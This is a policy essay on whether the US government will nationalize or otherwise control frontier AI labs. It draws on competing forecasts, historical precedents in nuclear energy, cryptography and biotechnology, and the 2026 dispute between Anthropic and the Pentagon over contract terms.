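- deal with the whole industry, including OpenAI and xAI, and not only the company that had cooperated most;
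- stop careless developers from building such systems and keep the designs from leaking to China;
- ask Congress for new powers;
- try to keep AI researchers on its side.

In March 2026 Wiblin saw none of this, only one company being punished over the terms of a contract. He therefore doubts that fear of AI's power explained the Pentagon's conduct, although he has some sympathy with Thompson's more general reasoning. The prediction could still prove true, because officials may come to share Amodei's view later, but the dispute is poor evidence for it. Wiblin's list can be used to recognise a government that has changed its mind.

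The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disputes the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons in *The most important question nobody’s asking about AI* (2026). He grants that no government would accept a veto from the only company able to make nuclear weapons. But he argues that a bomb does one thing, while AI resembles industrialization, which changed the whole economy and also made aerial bombing and chemical weapons possible. Free societies responded to industrialization by restricting particular weapons and uses, rather than by giving the state a right to any factory it wanted, and he wants them to do the same with AI.

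He also objects that many companies can build these models, so the Pentagon could have hired one of Anthropic's competitors instead. He expects this to continue, with models as good as today's best becoming widely available within about a year. He says that his disagreement with people like Thompson depends on this expectation. He agrees that a company should not stay private if it gained a lead that nobody could close and could use that lead to take over the world.

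The comparison with industry is a reasonable guide to what governments should do, but it is less helpful for predicting what they will do, since governments directed large parts of industry during both world wars. Competition between labs removes much of the reason to break any single company, but it also means that a government that feared the technology would have more companies to control. Such a government would probably regulate them all before it took over one.

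### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a bolder forecast in 2024 in "The Project", another chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. He called it "an insane proposition" that the government would let a start-up develop something even more capable.

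One of Aschenbrenner's main reasons is that he doesn't believe a private company can protect its model weights from theft by Chinese intelligence without the state's help in vetting staff, guarding buildings and punishing leaks. The rivalry with China also makes speed important. If a lead of a few months could decide which country dominates the other, officials would want to direct the work and remove obstacles to building the power plants and data centres it needed. He also thinks a technology with such military importance requires a chain of command that ends with the President, not a company's board.

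He expected officials to react slowly at first and then very quickly, as they did with Covid in early 2020. He wrote that by 2026 or 2027, people in the Pentagon and Congress would be asking whether the country needed a government-led programme.

The model for government control is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Physicists warned the US government in 1939 that a bomb might be possible and that Germany might get it first. For two years officials spent little on the idea. In 1942 the Army took charge, gathered scientists at secret sites and spent about $2 billion. Aschenbrenner compares AI researchers to the physicists of 1939 and China to Germany.

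The comparison with the Manhattan Project fits how officials might change their minds better than it fits the industry they would take over. No private companies were building atomic bombs when the Army took on the work in 1942, whereas AI labs are private companies and, as Thompson pointed out to TBPN, the government is one of their many customers.

Aschenbrenner imagined that the project might be a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government, perhaps nominally voluntary, or an arrangement like the one Boeing and Lockheed Martin have with the Pentagon. He expected a few hundred leading researchers to move to a secure site. His forecast could therefore come true while shareholders still owned the companies, as long as the people who build the most capable models answered to the government.

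### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that an American Manhattan Project for AI would be a mistake because China would try to stop it. A huge, secret site would be easy to spot from space, and its purpose easy to guess. They expect rivals to sabotage any state that comes close to a decisive advantage, and they call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

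A state that sees a rival close to building overwhelmingly powerful AI has reason to fear for its survival, either because the rival will dominate it or because the rival will lose control of the system. The threatened state can use spies to sabotage a training run, launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, or, as a last resort, fire missiles at the building. If each side knows that the other can do this, neither has much to gain from rushing to dominate.

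Thompson describes a version of the same danger involving TSMC, the Taiwanese company whose chips the whole AI industry depends on. He argues that if American rules cut China off from those chips and AI became as powerful as Amodei expects, China's best move might be to destroy TSMC so that nobody had AI. He proposes keeping China dependent on Taiwan by selling China somewhat older chips and letting Chinese companies have chips made in Taiwan. He admits that this would also help China develop military AI.

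Under MAIM, each government would need to know what its rivals' labs were doing and be able to disrupt them. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to tell one another what would provoke an attack, build data centres away from cities, and allow enough inspection that nobody attacks by mistake.

The theory also requires the US government to be able to stop a private lab's training run. If China feared a run in Texas, it would hold the US government responsible, whoever owned the data centre, and an American promise to hold back would be worth little if the government could not enforce it. So even a strategy that rejects a state project gives the government a reason to control how fast private labs move and how well they guard their models, though it does not need to own the labs.

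It is much less certain whether the stand-off would be stable. A nuclear launch is easy to recognise, but AI improves gradually, and a state may not know which training run to stop. Some progress comes from better methods, which satellites cannot detect. A missile strike on a data centre would be an act of war, so other states might not believe a threat to carry one out until very late.

### Control without ownership

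Researchers at Convergence Analysis, an AI policy think tank, made the main rival prediction to Aschenbrenner's. They consider a single government-led project unlikely for legal, political and practical reasons. The AI industry is very different from nuclear research in the 1940s because it has more than $1 trillion in private funding, employs tens of thousands of people and affects the whole economy. They expect soft nationalization, in which the US government gradually gains control through many separate policies while the companies remain in private hands.

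Dwarkesh Patel describes some of the ways a president can already put pressure on AI labs. The federal government issues permits for the power plants that data centres need, and it enforces antitrust law. It also has contracts with the large technology companies that supply the labs with chips and money, and it could require those companies, openly or otherwise, to drop a troublesome lab. Patel thinks the threat of losing these contracts will have less force once AI is part of every product. A supplier that has to choose between its AI provider and the Pentagon may then give up the Pentagon, which provides only a tiny fraction of its revenue.

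The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that most military technology stays in private industry. Lockheed Martin makes fighter jets and General Dynamics builds nuclear submarines, and the government controls what the companies do with them through orders, secrecy rules and export licences. If AI follows that pattern, officials could regard it as a vital weapon and still leave it privately owned. However, the government is almost the only buyer of fighter jets, so it can set its terms without passing a law. An AI lab with millions of other customers can refuse those terms, as Anthropic did, so the government would need to rely more on legislation or threats.

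Cost is another reason to expect governments to control AI labs without owning them. Thompson told TBPN that Robert Noyce, a founder of Intel, decided the company would sell chips to the government but not design them for it. Designing chips cost so much up front that Intel needed the largest possible market to recover the money. Thompson thinks AI is an extreme case of this. He puts the industry's investment at close to $1 trillion a year, while government contracts are worth single-digit billions. A state that bought the labs would take on their bills and might frighten off the investors who now pay them, whereas licensing the labs or setting security rules would cost it very little.

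Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but that this did not seem very likely on the current path. He runs one of the companies that could be nationalized, so his forecast is not neutral.

Soft nationalization is a weak prediction because its supporters could count almost any new rule as a success. A stricter test would be who has the final say over starting a large training run, releasing a model, choosing customers and giving staff access to the weights. If the government decided most of these, it would control the lab regardless of who owned the shares.

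### Whether the public should own the labs

Some people, including Daalder, want the government to do more than these forecasts expect. But his comparison with nuclear weapons supports public control better than public ownership, since American companies own nuclear reactors under federal licence.

Ackerman also distrusts the labs' owners, whom he calls oligarchs. He argues that people's jobs and freedom are at stake as well as their lives. He opens with Anthropic's view that regulators should block a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and he reads this as permission to harm fewer.

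Others argue for public ownership without any claim about weapons. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning the two companies into government agencies that produce AI as a public good. Product development would work like a national laboratory, with congressional oversight. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that if executives are right that their products will wreck millions of livelihoods, they can hardly call partial nationalization unfair. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, which opposes the idea, describes the debate as moving from how to regulate AI to who owns it and the wealth it produces.

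Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes every form of state ownership, including small shareholdings. He argues that officials would pick which companies and methods survive, so fewer new ones would appear, and that companies would compete for political favour. He also warns that the United States would lose the private investment that put it ahead of other countries, and that a government with a stake in AI companies could influence their models' output.

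He gives two examples of the political dangers. The Trump administration used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. In the 1970s the economist Alfred Kahn led the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and fares, and found it so protective of the existing airlines that he helped abolish it.

These examples are stronger evidence against letting officials run a business than against safety rules. When Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, it left the Federal Aviation Administration in charge of aircraft safety, and Amodei wants a similar agency for AI. Thierer accepts generally applicable regulation as an alternative to government ownership. His warning that the state would slow innovation is also unlikely to persuade people who think the next model could help kill millions, because they may want innovation slowed.

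Dwarkesh Patel worries about government regulation of AI as well as government ownership. He fears that a future leader could use vague terms such as "catastrophic risk" to block a model that criticises the government's tariffs or refuses to help with surveillance. He agrees with Thompson and Aschenbrenner that it is crazy to leave such a technology to private companies, but he doesn't think the government would be any better, and he says nobody is qualified for the job. Smith fears instead that a few company heads will command AI systems stronger than any state. Much of the disagreement is about which abuse of power is more likely. A law that defined the dangers narrowly and let companies challenge decisions in court would answer part of Patel's objection, but a government set on abuse might ignore it.

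### Officials' beliefs and the forecast

David Sacks, President Trump's chief adviser on AI until March 2026, argues that AI executives invite the state to seize their products when they compare them to nuclear weapons. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Sacks warned against nationalization while Trump was considering public stakes in AI companies.

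Sacks also thinks the comparison is wrong. While still in office, he told The Hugh Hewitt Show that it was "highly overstretched", in part because AI is a consumer technology. His charge can be fair even if the comparison is accurate, since a true warning can also persuade a government to act. Amodei himself asks for government power over releases, so he can't object to all the government control his warning might lead to.

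The effect of belief on a forecast is easy to work out with invented numbers. Suppose "intervention" means a new, binding government power to block the release of AI models. Suppose also that its chance is 0.8 if officials believe AI is at the level of a weapon of mass destruction, and 0.15 if they don't. Then:

*chance of intervention = (chance officials believe × 0.8) + (chance they do not × 0.15)*

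| Chance that officials believe it | Calculation | Chance of intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 + 0.135 | about 0.22 |
| 0.3 | 0.24 + 0.105 | about 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 + 0.075 | about 0.48 |
| 0.7 | 0.56 + 0.045 | about 0.61 |

Raising the chance of belief from 0.1 to 0.7 nearly triples the chance of intervention. The formula does not include the actual danger, so the forecasts would be the same if AI were harmless. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* similarly argues that full state control depends on how each government perceives the risk.

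Real danger still matters because it can change what officials believe, through tests, incidents or the kind of attack Smith expects. It may already have done so. The reporter Amrith Ramkumar told PBS in June 2026 that the Trump administration had long left the industry alone, and he linked its change of attitude to the release of Mythos. The change followed a demonstration of ability and came before any mass-casualty attack.

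The figure of 0.15 may be too low, because governments have other reasons to step in. According to Fortune (2026), Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, told his peers that the push to nationalize the labs was gaining momentum because AI companies threatened office jobs while refusing to help the military. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports that Sacks, who doubts the danger, predicted in November 2026 that Democrats would create a federal department to approve frontier models and use it for censorship. If such motives raised the 0.15 to 0.5, the same change in belief would move the forecast only from 0.53 to 0.71.

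State ownership has to be estimated separately. Suppose its chance is 10% if officials believe in the danger and 2% if they don't. The same change in belief then raises the forecast for state ownership from about 3% to about 8%, far below the forecast for governments gaining the power to block releases.

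## How governments treated earlier dangerous technologies

The chances of state ownership used above are invented, and better estimates might come from history. Since 1940 the United States has dealt with three technologies that officials considered dangerous and that also had large civilian uses: nuclear energy, cryptography and genetic engineering. The government put nuclear energy under state ownership, controlled cryptography mainly through export licences, and left genetic engineering largely to universities and companies.

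| | Nuclear energy | Cryptography | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who developed it | A government project, with universities and contractors | Government agencies, then academics and companies from the 1970s | Academic scientists, then companies |
| How clear the danger was when the state acted | Theoretical in 1942, proven by 1945 | Clear to intelligence agencies, disputed by industry | Uncertain in the 1970s |
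| Main legal tool | State ownership | Export licences | Conditions on research grants |
| What stayed private | Uranium mining and work under contract | Research and sales at home | Almost the whole industry |
| How control changed | Licensed companies could own reactors from 1954 and fuel from 1964 | Most export limits had gone by 2000 | Research rules loosened, but rules on dangerous pathogens tightened |

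### Nuclear energy becomes a state monopoly

Private companies did much of the Manhattan Project's work. DuPont designed, built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State, while Union Carbide and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The Army owned the plants, decided what they would make and paid the costs. DuPont, which critics had called a "merchant of death" over its profits from the First World War, took a one-dollar fee and gave up the patents.

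The government needed the companies' skill as well as their labour. DuPont's engineers built extra fuel channels into the first Hanford reactor that some physicists thought unnecessary. Those channels saved the project when the reactor unexpectedly shut down in September 1944. A government that took charge of AI might likewise leave most of the researchers on company payrolls.

The US Army took over atomic bomb research in 1942, before anyone had shown that a bomb was possible, so a government can take control of a technology before it is proven to work, at least in wartime. Congress gave the government a legal monopoly on atomic energy only in August 1946, a year after Hiroshima.

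In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress called the bomb's military significance "evident". It admitted that it could not yet judge the effects of civilian nuclear energy, and it expected to revise the law. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* likewise notes that the future of nuclear energy looked as uncertain to the people who built the nuclear order as the future of AI looks to policymakers now. Despite that uncertainty, Congress took control of almost everything:

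- **Plants:** only the new Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body, could own a plant able to make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time.
- **Material:** all plutonium and enriched uranium became government property, even if a researcher had lawfully made it with private money. Owners received compensation.
- **Knowledge:** "restricted data" meant all data on making atomic weapons, producing the material for them or using that material for power. Anyone who passed it on in order to harm the United States could face the death penalty.
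- **Inventions:** Congress revoked patents that were useful only for weapons or for making their material, again with compensation.
- **Contractors:** companies could still run the Commission's plants if they accepted frequent inspections and let the FBI investigate staff who would see restricted data.

Congress let uranium miners stay in business but required a licence to transfer their ore. It also let universities keep small research facilities that could not produce enough material for a bomb. A similar law for AI would need its own threshold, perhaps based on computing power, and officials would have to change it whenever training methods improved.

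State ownership did not restrain the growth of the American nuclear stockpile, which went from about ten bombs in 1946 to more than a thousand in 1953. Secrecy preserved the American lead only briefly, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. In 1979, a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information.

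### The failure of the Baruch Plan

While Congress was writing the 1946 Act, the United States was proposing to give up its monopoly. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, starting with uranium mines. No country would be able to veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. The United States would destroy its bombs once the controls were in place.

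The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect because the Soviet Union did not agree to it.

Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, whose work Hatz reviews, blame the plan's failure on growing Cold War hostility, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and political manoeuvring in Washington. Benjamin Boudreaux, another scholar Hatz reviews, argues that Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. If he is right, a plan for international control of AI proposed by the country with the best models would face the same suspicion.

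The domestic monopoly that Congress created did not depend on the talks. Under the 1946 Act, a future international agreement would override any conflicting parts of the law, but sharing information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any other country was forbidden until Congress was satisfied with international safeguards. This cut off even Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. A government that fears both a technology and rival countries can take control at home without an international agreement.

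International controls came later and were less ambitious. The International Atomic Energy Agency dates from 1957 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty from 1968. Boudreaux thinks the treaty became possible because by then the two superpowers could destroy each other and neither wanted more nuclear states. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, Michael Vermeer counts ten states that have ever acquired nuclear weapons. President Kennedy had feared there would be 15 to 25 by the 1970s.

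### Companies return to nuclear energy

Congress ended the government's monopoly on reactors after eight years with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which allowed companies to own reactors under licence and aimed to encourage "widespread participation" in peaceful uses of atomic energy. The government still owned the enriched uranium and plutonium, including the fuel inside companies' reactors.

Private investors still hesitated, because no insurer would cover the worst accident. In 1957 Congress limited the companies' liability and promised public money above what insurers would pay. In 1964 it allowed private ownership of the fuel too. Both laws amended the 1954 findings, according to the notes in the U.S. Code.

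The danger had not receded when Congress let companies back into the nuclear industry in 1954. The United States had tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device in 1953. But a civilian market now seemed possible, and secrecy was less useful once the Soviet Union and Britain had their own bombs. The state kept control of weapons, and power stations became an ordinary, heavily regulated business. The 1954 Act also shows that a government can keep the power to take over an industry without using it, since it allowed the Commission to take back nuclear material and operate licensed plants if Congress declared a war or national emergency.

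### Cryptography as a munition

The government had a near-monopoly on strong cryptography until the 1970s, though no law gave it one. Vermeer explains that there was little commercial demand for encryption before computers began exchanging business data. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met set up a secure connection.

The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, feared that foreign governments would adopt ciphers it could not read. It tried and failed to persuade the National Science Foundation to stop funding cryptography research. An NSA employee also warned a professional society of engineers that a symposium might break the rules on arms exports. When the press reported this, Congress held hearings. In 1979 the agency began to talk openly with universities, which accepted a limited security review of research papers.

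The main legal restriction on encryption was export control. Encryption products were on the same list of munitions as missiles and tanks, so a company needed a licence to sell them abroad. Americans could use any encryption they liked within the United States. By the early 1990s companies could readily export software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which gives about a trillion possible keys. In 1995 a French researcher found a 40-bit key by trying possible keys on borrowed computers for eight days.

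In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen in. Use of the chip would be voluntary. Civil-liberties groups and technology companies objected, and foreign customers had no reason to buy a telephone that the American government could tap. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the part of the chip that gave police access, and few people ever bought a telephone containing the chip.

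The export rules also faced First Amendment challenges. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that its source code was speech. An appeals court agreed in 1999 but then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case. In a separate case in 2000, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. The rules had also led to some absurd results, as when officials let an engineer export a book that contained encryption code but not a disk with the same code.

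By then the government was already loosening its controls. A 1996 National Academies report had concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. That year President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the munitions list, and in January 2000 his administration allowed companies to export most encryption products of any strength after a review. Vermeer concludes that the controls had probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but the users who worried the government most could still get it. The controls also cost American companies sales and left weak "export-grade" settings in software, which caused security flaws that researchers were still finding decades later.

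For about 20 years, American law treated encryption as a weapon, but the government never took over a company that made it. The legal label gave officials power over exports and little else. The feared harm was also much less direct than a nuclear attack, since encryption would deprive spies and police of information they might need to prevent one. The case is therefore weak evidence of what officials would do if they thought a software company could kill millions, though it is better evidence of whether they could stop the software from spreading.

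### Genetic engineering and dangerous pathogens

Scientists themselves raised the alarm about genetic engineering. In the early 1970s they learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that an altered microbe might escape and cause cancer. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to pause the riskiest experiments, and they did. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. The organisers deliberately kept biological weapons off the agenda.

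The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. The guidelines prohibited some experiments and required special laboratories for others. A university that broke them could lose its grants, but a company that took no federal money could ignore them. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to extend the rules to industry, but none became law. The feared accidents did not happen, and the NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978.

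Private ownership grew stronger as the biotechnology industry developed. In 1980 the Supreme Court allowed a patent on a living, genetically altered bacterium, whereas in 1946 Congress had revoked private patents on making bomb material. From 1986 the government regulated the new products mostly under existing laws on drugs, food, pesticides and plants.

Controls on dangerous pathogens, by contrast, started loose and became stricter. In 1995 a man in Ohio with links to white supremacists ordered plague bacteria by mail from a supplier, and police struggled to find a serious crime to charge him with. Congress then ordered controls on transfers of the most dangerous agents, and tightened the rules after the anthrax letters of 2001. Laboratories that hold any of several dozen listed pathogens and toxins must now register with the government, accept inspections and submit their staff to FBI checks.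 Private companies may still hold most of the listed agents.

Smallpox is the main exception. Under an international agreement, only two laboratories keep the virus, one run by the American government and the other by the Russian government, and unauthorised possession is a serious crime in the United States. The state took exclusive control of one exceptionally dangerous virus and left the surrounding industry in private hands.

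Vermeer presents Asilomar as a success in which a small group of researchers agreed on the risks. He contrasts it with 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies, having broken his country's rules and ignored repeated warnings from other scientists. Some researchers had known of the work and did not stop it. But Vermeer deliberately leaves out biological weapons and the rules on pathogens, which are the part of the history most relevant to mass destruction. The Soviet Union sent scientists to Asilomar and had signed the treaty banning biological weapons, but neither the scientists' agreement nor the treaty stopped it from secretly expanding its own weapons programme at the time.

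### The steel seizure case

Congress established the government's nuclear monopoly through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. A president who tried to take over an AI lab without an act of Congress would face the precedent of Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952), in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman lacked the authority to seize steel mills during the Korean War.

On 8 April 1952, hours before a national steel strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. He argued that a stoppage would endanger soldiers in Korea and the atomic weapons programme. The arrangement was mild by the standards of nationalization, since the companies' presidents stayed on as managers for the government and the companies could keep paying dividends.

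In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's power to seize property must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorised Truman's seizure. His role as commander in chief did not allow him to take private property to keep factories running. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes.

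Later courts have relied most on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which ranks a president's power by what Congress has done. That power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against the will of Congress. Jackson placed the steel seizure in the weakest category because Congress had set other procedures for taking over plants. One of them, in a 1948 law, let the president seize a factory that failed to fill a defence order, but Truman had not used it.

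None of this protects an AI company from Congress. Black wrote that Congress can authorise the taking of private property for public use, and Jackson supposed nobody doubted that it could make war supply a government enterprise. But the Constitution requires fair compensation. Justice William Douglas reasoned that only Congress could authorise a seizure, because only it could raise the money to pay for one. Compensation was small in 1946 because the government already owned the important plants, but it would be enormous for the leading AI labs.

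The decision also leaves a president other ways to apply pressure, such as contracts and export controls. It came eight weeks after the seizure. Truman could still hand back the mills, but a government that seized an AI lab for that long could copy its model weights, and a court order to return the lab would not undo the copying.

### What three cases can show

The state took ownership in one case out of three. Even if these were random draws from a large set of dangerous technologies, that result would be consistent with a true takeover rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. In fact, all three cases are American and date from the same few decades, and officials in the later cases knew what had happened in the earlier ones.

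The government takeover of nuclear energy is a single case, and it doesn't show that governments always take over technologies of mass destruction. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the nuclear case closely, warn about the limits of relying on one example. People usually choose it because the bomb was so destructive, but nuclear technology was unusual in other ways too. The government paid for it from the start, in wartime, it depended on a scarce material, and there was no civilian market. Any of these could explain state ownership as well as the danger does, and a single case can't show which of them led to it.

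Changes within each case offer a little evidence about what determines ownership. Nuclear weapons became far more powerful between 1946 and 1954, yet Congress loosened its control of the civilian nuclear industry. After the anthrax letters, the US government tightened its rules on pathogens but made no move to nationalize biotechnology companies. In both cases, an existing or prospective civilian market seems to have mattered at least as much to ownership as the level of danger did.

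War has led the American government to take over private industries that did not make weapons of mass destruction. In 1917 the Navy took control of nearly all private radio stations, and the government took over the railways at the end of that year. Both went back to their owners in 1920, although the Navy had asked Congress for a permanent monopoly on radio. These cases resemble a takeover of AI labs more closely than the Manhattan Project does, because the government took over companies that already existed. They suggest that a major war would make a takeover of the labs much more likely, but that the takeover might not last.

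*Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, Jade Leung's 2019 Oxford doctoral thesis, compared aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography, which she chose because each had wide economic uses as well as military importance. She argued that the state comes to depend on companies for the best technology and, as the technology matures, tries to stop companies and researchers from spreading it to foreign adversaries. She predicted that AI companies would face more legal limits and more pressure to serve national defence, and that the state would tighten its control through tools such as export restrictions. American controls on AI chips and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic both fit that forecast, and neither involves state ownership. But her choice of cases makes a government takeover look less likely because it leaves out nuclear weapons, while studying only nuclear weapons has the opposite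 effect.

### Which case AI resembles

AI most resembles nuclear energy in that training a frontier model is expensive and requires scarce advanced chips. Vermeer thinks nuclear-style controls could suit AI if it proves seriously dangerous, stays expensive to develop and depends on physical equipment that governments can monitor. The fear that one state might gain a decisive strategic advantage also has the same source as the fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb. If that fear became widespread during a war, the nuclear case would be a better guide than it is now.

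Finished models are more like encryption software. Anyone can copy them, foreign competitors offer their own, and businesses across much of the economy want to use them. Industry would probably resist controls on published weights, and the controls might be challenged in court, though it is unclear whether judges would treat a file of numbers that nobody can read as speech. Vermeer warns governments against relying on controls over software or weights, and against policies that set national security against the economy.

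AI looks most like biotechnology in its ownership, since private companies lead the work. Some of the researchers who know AI best have warned about it, but they have not agreed on the risks as the scientists at Asilomar did. Vermeer notes that when the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in 2023, developers ignored it, including many who had signed the call.

None of the three cases involves a large private industry already making something proven capable of mass destruction. Pathogens are the closest case, and the rules on them suggest registration, inspections and background checks for AI labs, with exclusive state control only for a few exceptionally dangerous models.

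## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's AI models, after the company refused to let the military use them for every lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had threatened to use a Korean War-era law to force the company to comply. Thompson wrote his prediction during this dispute. Nine months of documents and rulings now make it possible to check his account against what officials said and did.

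### The contract and the two refusals

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026) sets out the facts that neither side disputes. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

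The military's version, Claude Gov, had looser rules than the commercial one. Users could analyse foreign intelligence and run offensive cyber operations, but the rules always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these written limits, because it could not see what the military typed into Claude Gov, and it could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

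In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth required similar wording in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them.

Amodei gave a different reason for each. He argued that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. For example, agencies can lawfully buy some personal data from brokers, and AI could combine it into profiles of millions of people. On weapons, he objected that Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill without human supervision, which is an objection to current models rather than to autonomous weapons in general.

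Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If both sides meant what they said, they were arguing about who would set the limits. Anthropic's terms gave the company a say, while the Pentagon wanted to be limited only by the law as the government's own lawyers interpreted it.

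### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.

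Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that relied on it. Hegseth then announced in a post that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Within days, agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission cut ties with the company.

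OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night. Altman said it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, terms that sound close to what Anthropic had asked for. But Hegseth's January memorandum required "any lawful use" wording in such contracts, so the prohibitions may add little to existing law. Amodei, who had just lost the Pentagon as a customer to OpenAI, took that view in a memo to his staff, calling the safeguards "safety theater".

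On 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, signed the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Defense Production Act requires companies to accept the president's defence orders and fill them before other orders, and wilful refusal is a crime. The Act also lets the government finance production and collect information from industry, and President Biden used it in 2023 to make AI labs report on their largest training runs. The original Act also let the government requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953.

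The government could most easily defend an order for an existing model, because Anthropic already sold Claude Gov, but it would have more trouble with the terms of sale. The Commerce Department's rules on priority orders let a company reject one if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could argue that its two limits were regular terms, since it had never sold Claude to the military without them. The government could reply that the rule covers prices and payment and doesn't let a seller restrict how the armed forces use what they buy.

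An order to change the model would be even harder to defend. If Claude refused a military request because of its training, Anthropic would have to retrain it to comply, and the result would arguably be a product the company did not already supply. The company might also claim that the government was forcing it to express things it did not believe, though courts have not settled whether training a model counts as speech. Hegseth chose the supply-chain designation instead, so the judges in this dispute never had to decide these points.

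### What a supply-chain designation forbids

Hegseth used two laws at once. Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which dates from 2011, lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of its national security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. Congress was worried about foreign suppliers who might hide malicious code in equipment. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) is broader. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or manipulate the covered technology, or add unwanted functions to it.

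Neither law supports everything that Trump and Hegseth announced on 27 February.

| Measure | What it forbids, and to whom | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive | Federal agencies may not use any Anthropic technology | Judge Lin ruled against the agencies that had carried it out |
| Hegseth's post | Companies that do business with the military may not deal with Anthropic at all | The government conceded that no statute allowed this |
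| Section 3252 designation | Suppliers may not put Anthropic's products in the Pentagon's national security systems | Judge Lin struck it down |
| FASCSA designation | The Pentagon can exclude Anthropic's products from its own systems and its contractors' work for it | The appeals court in Washington upheld it |

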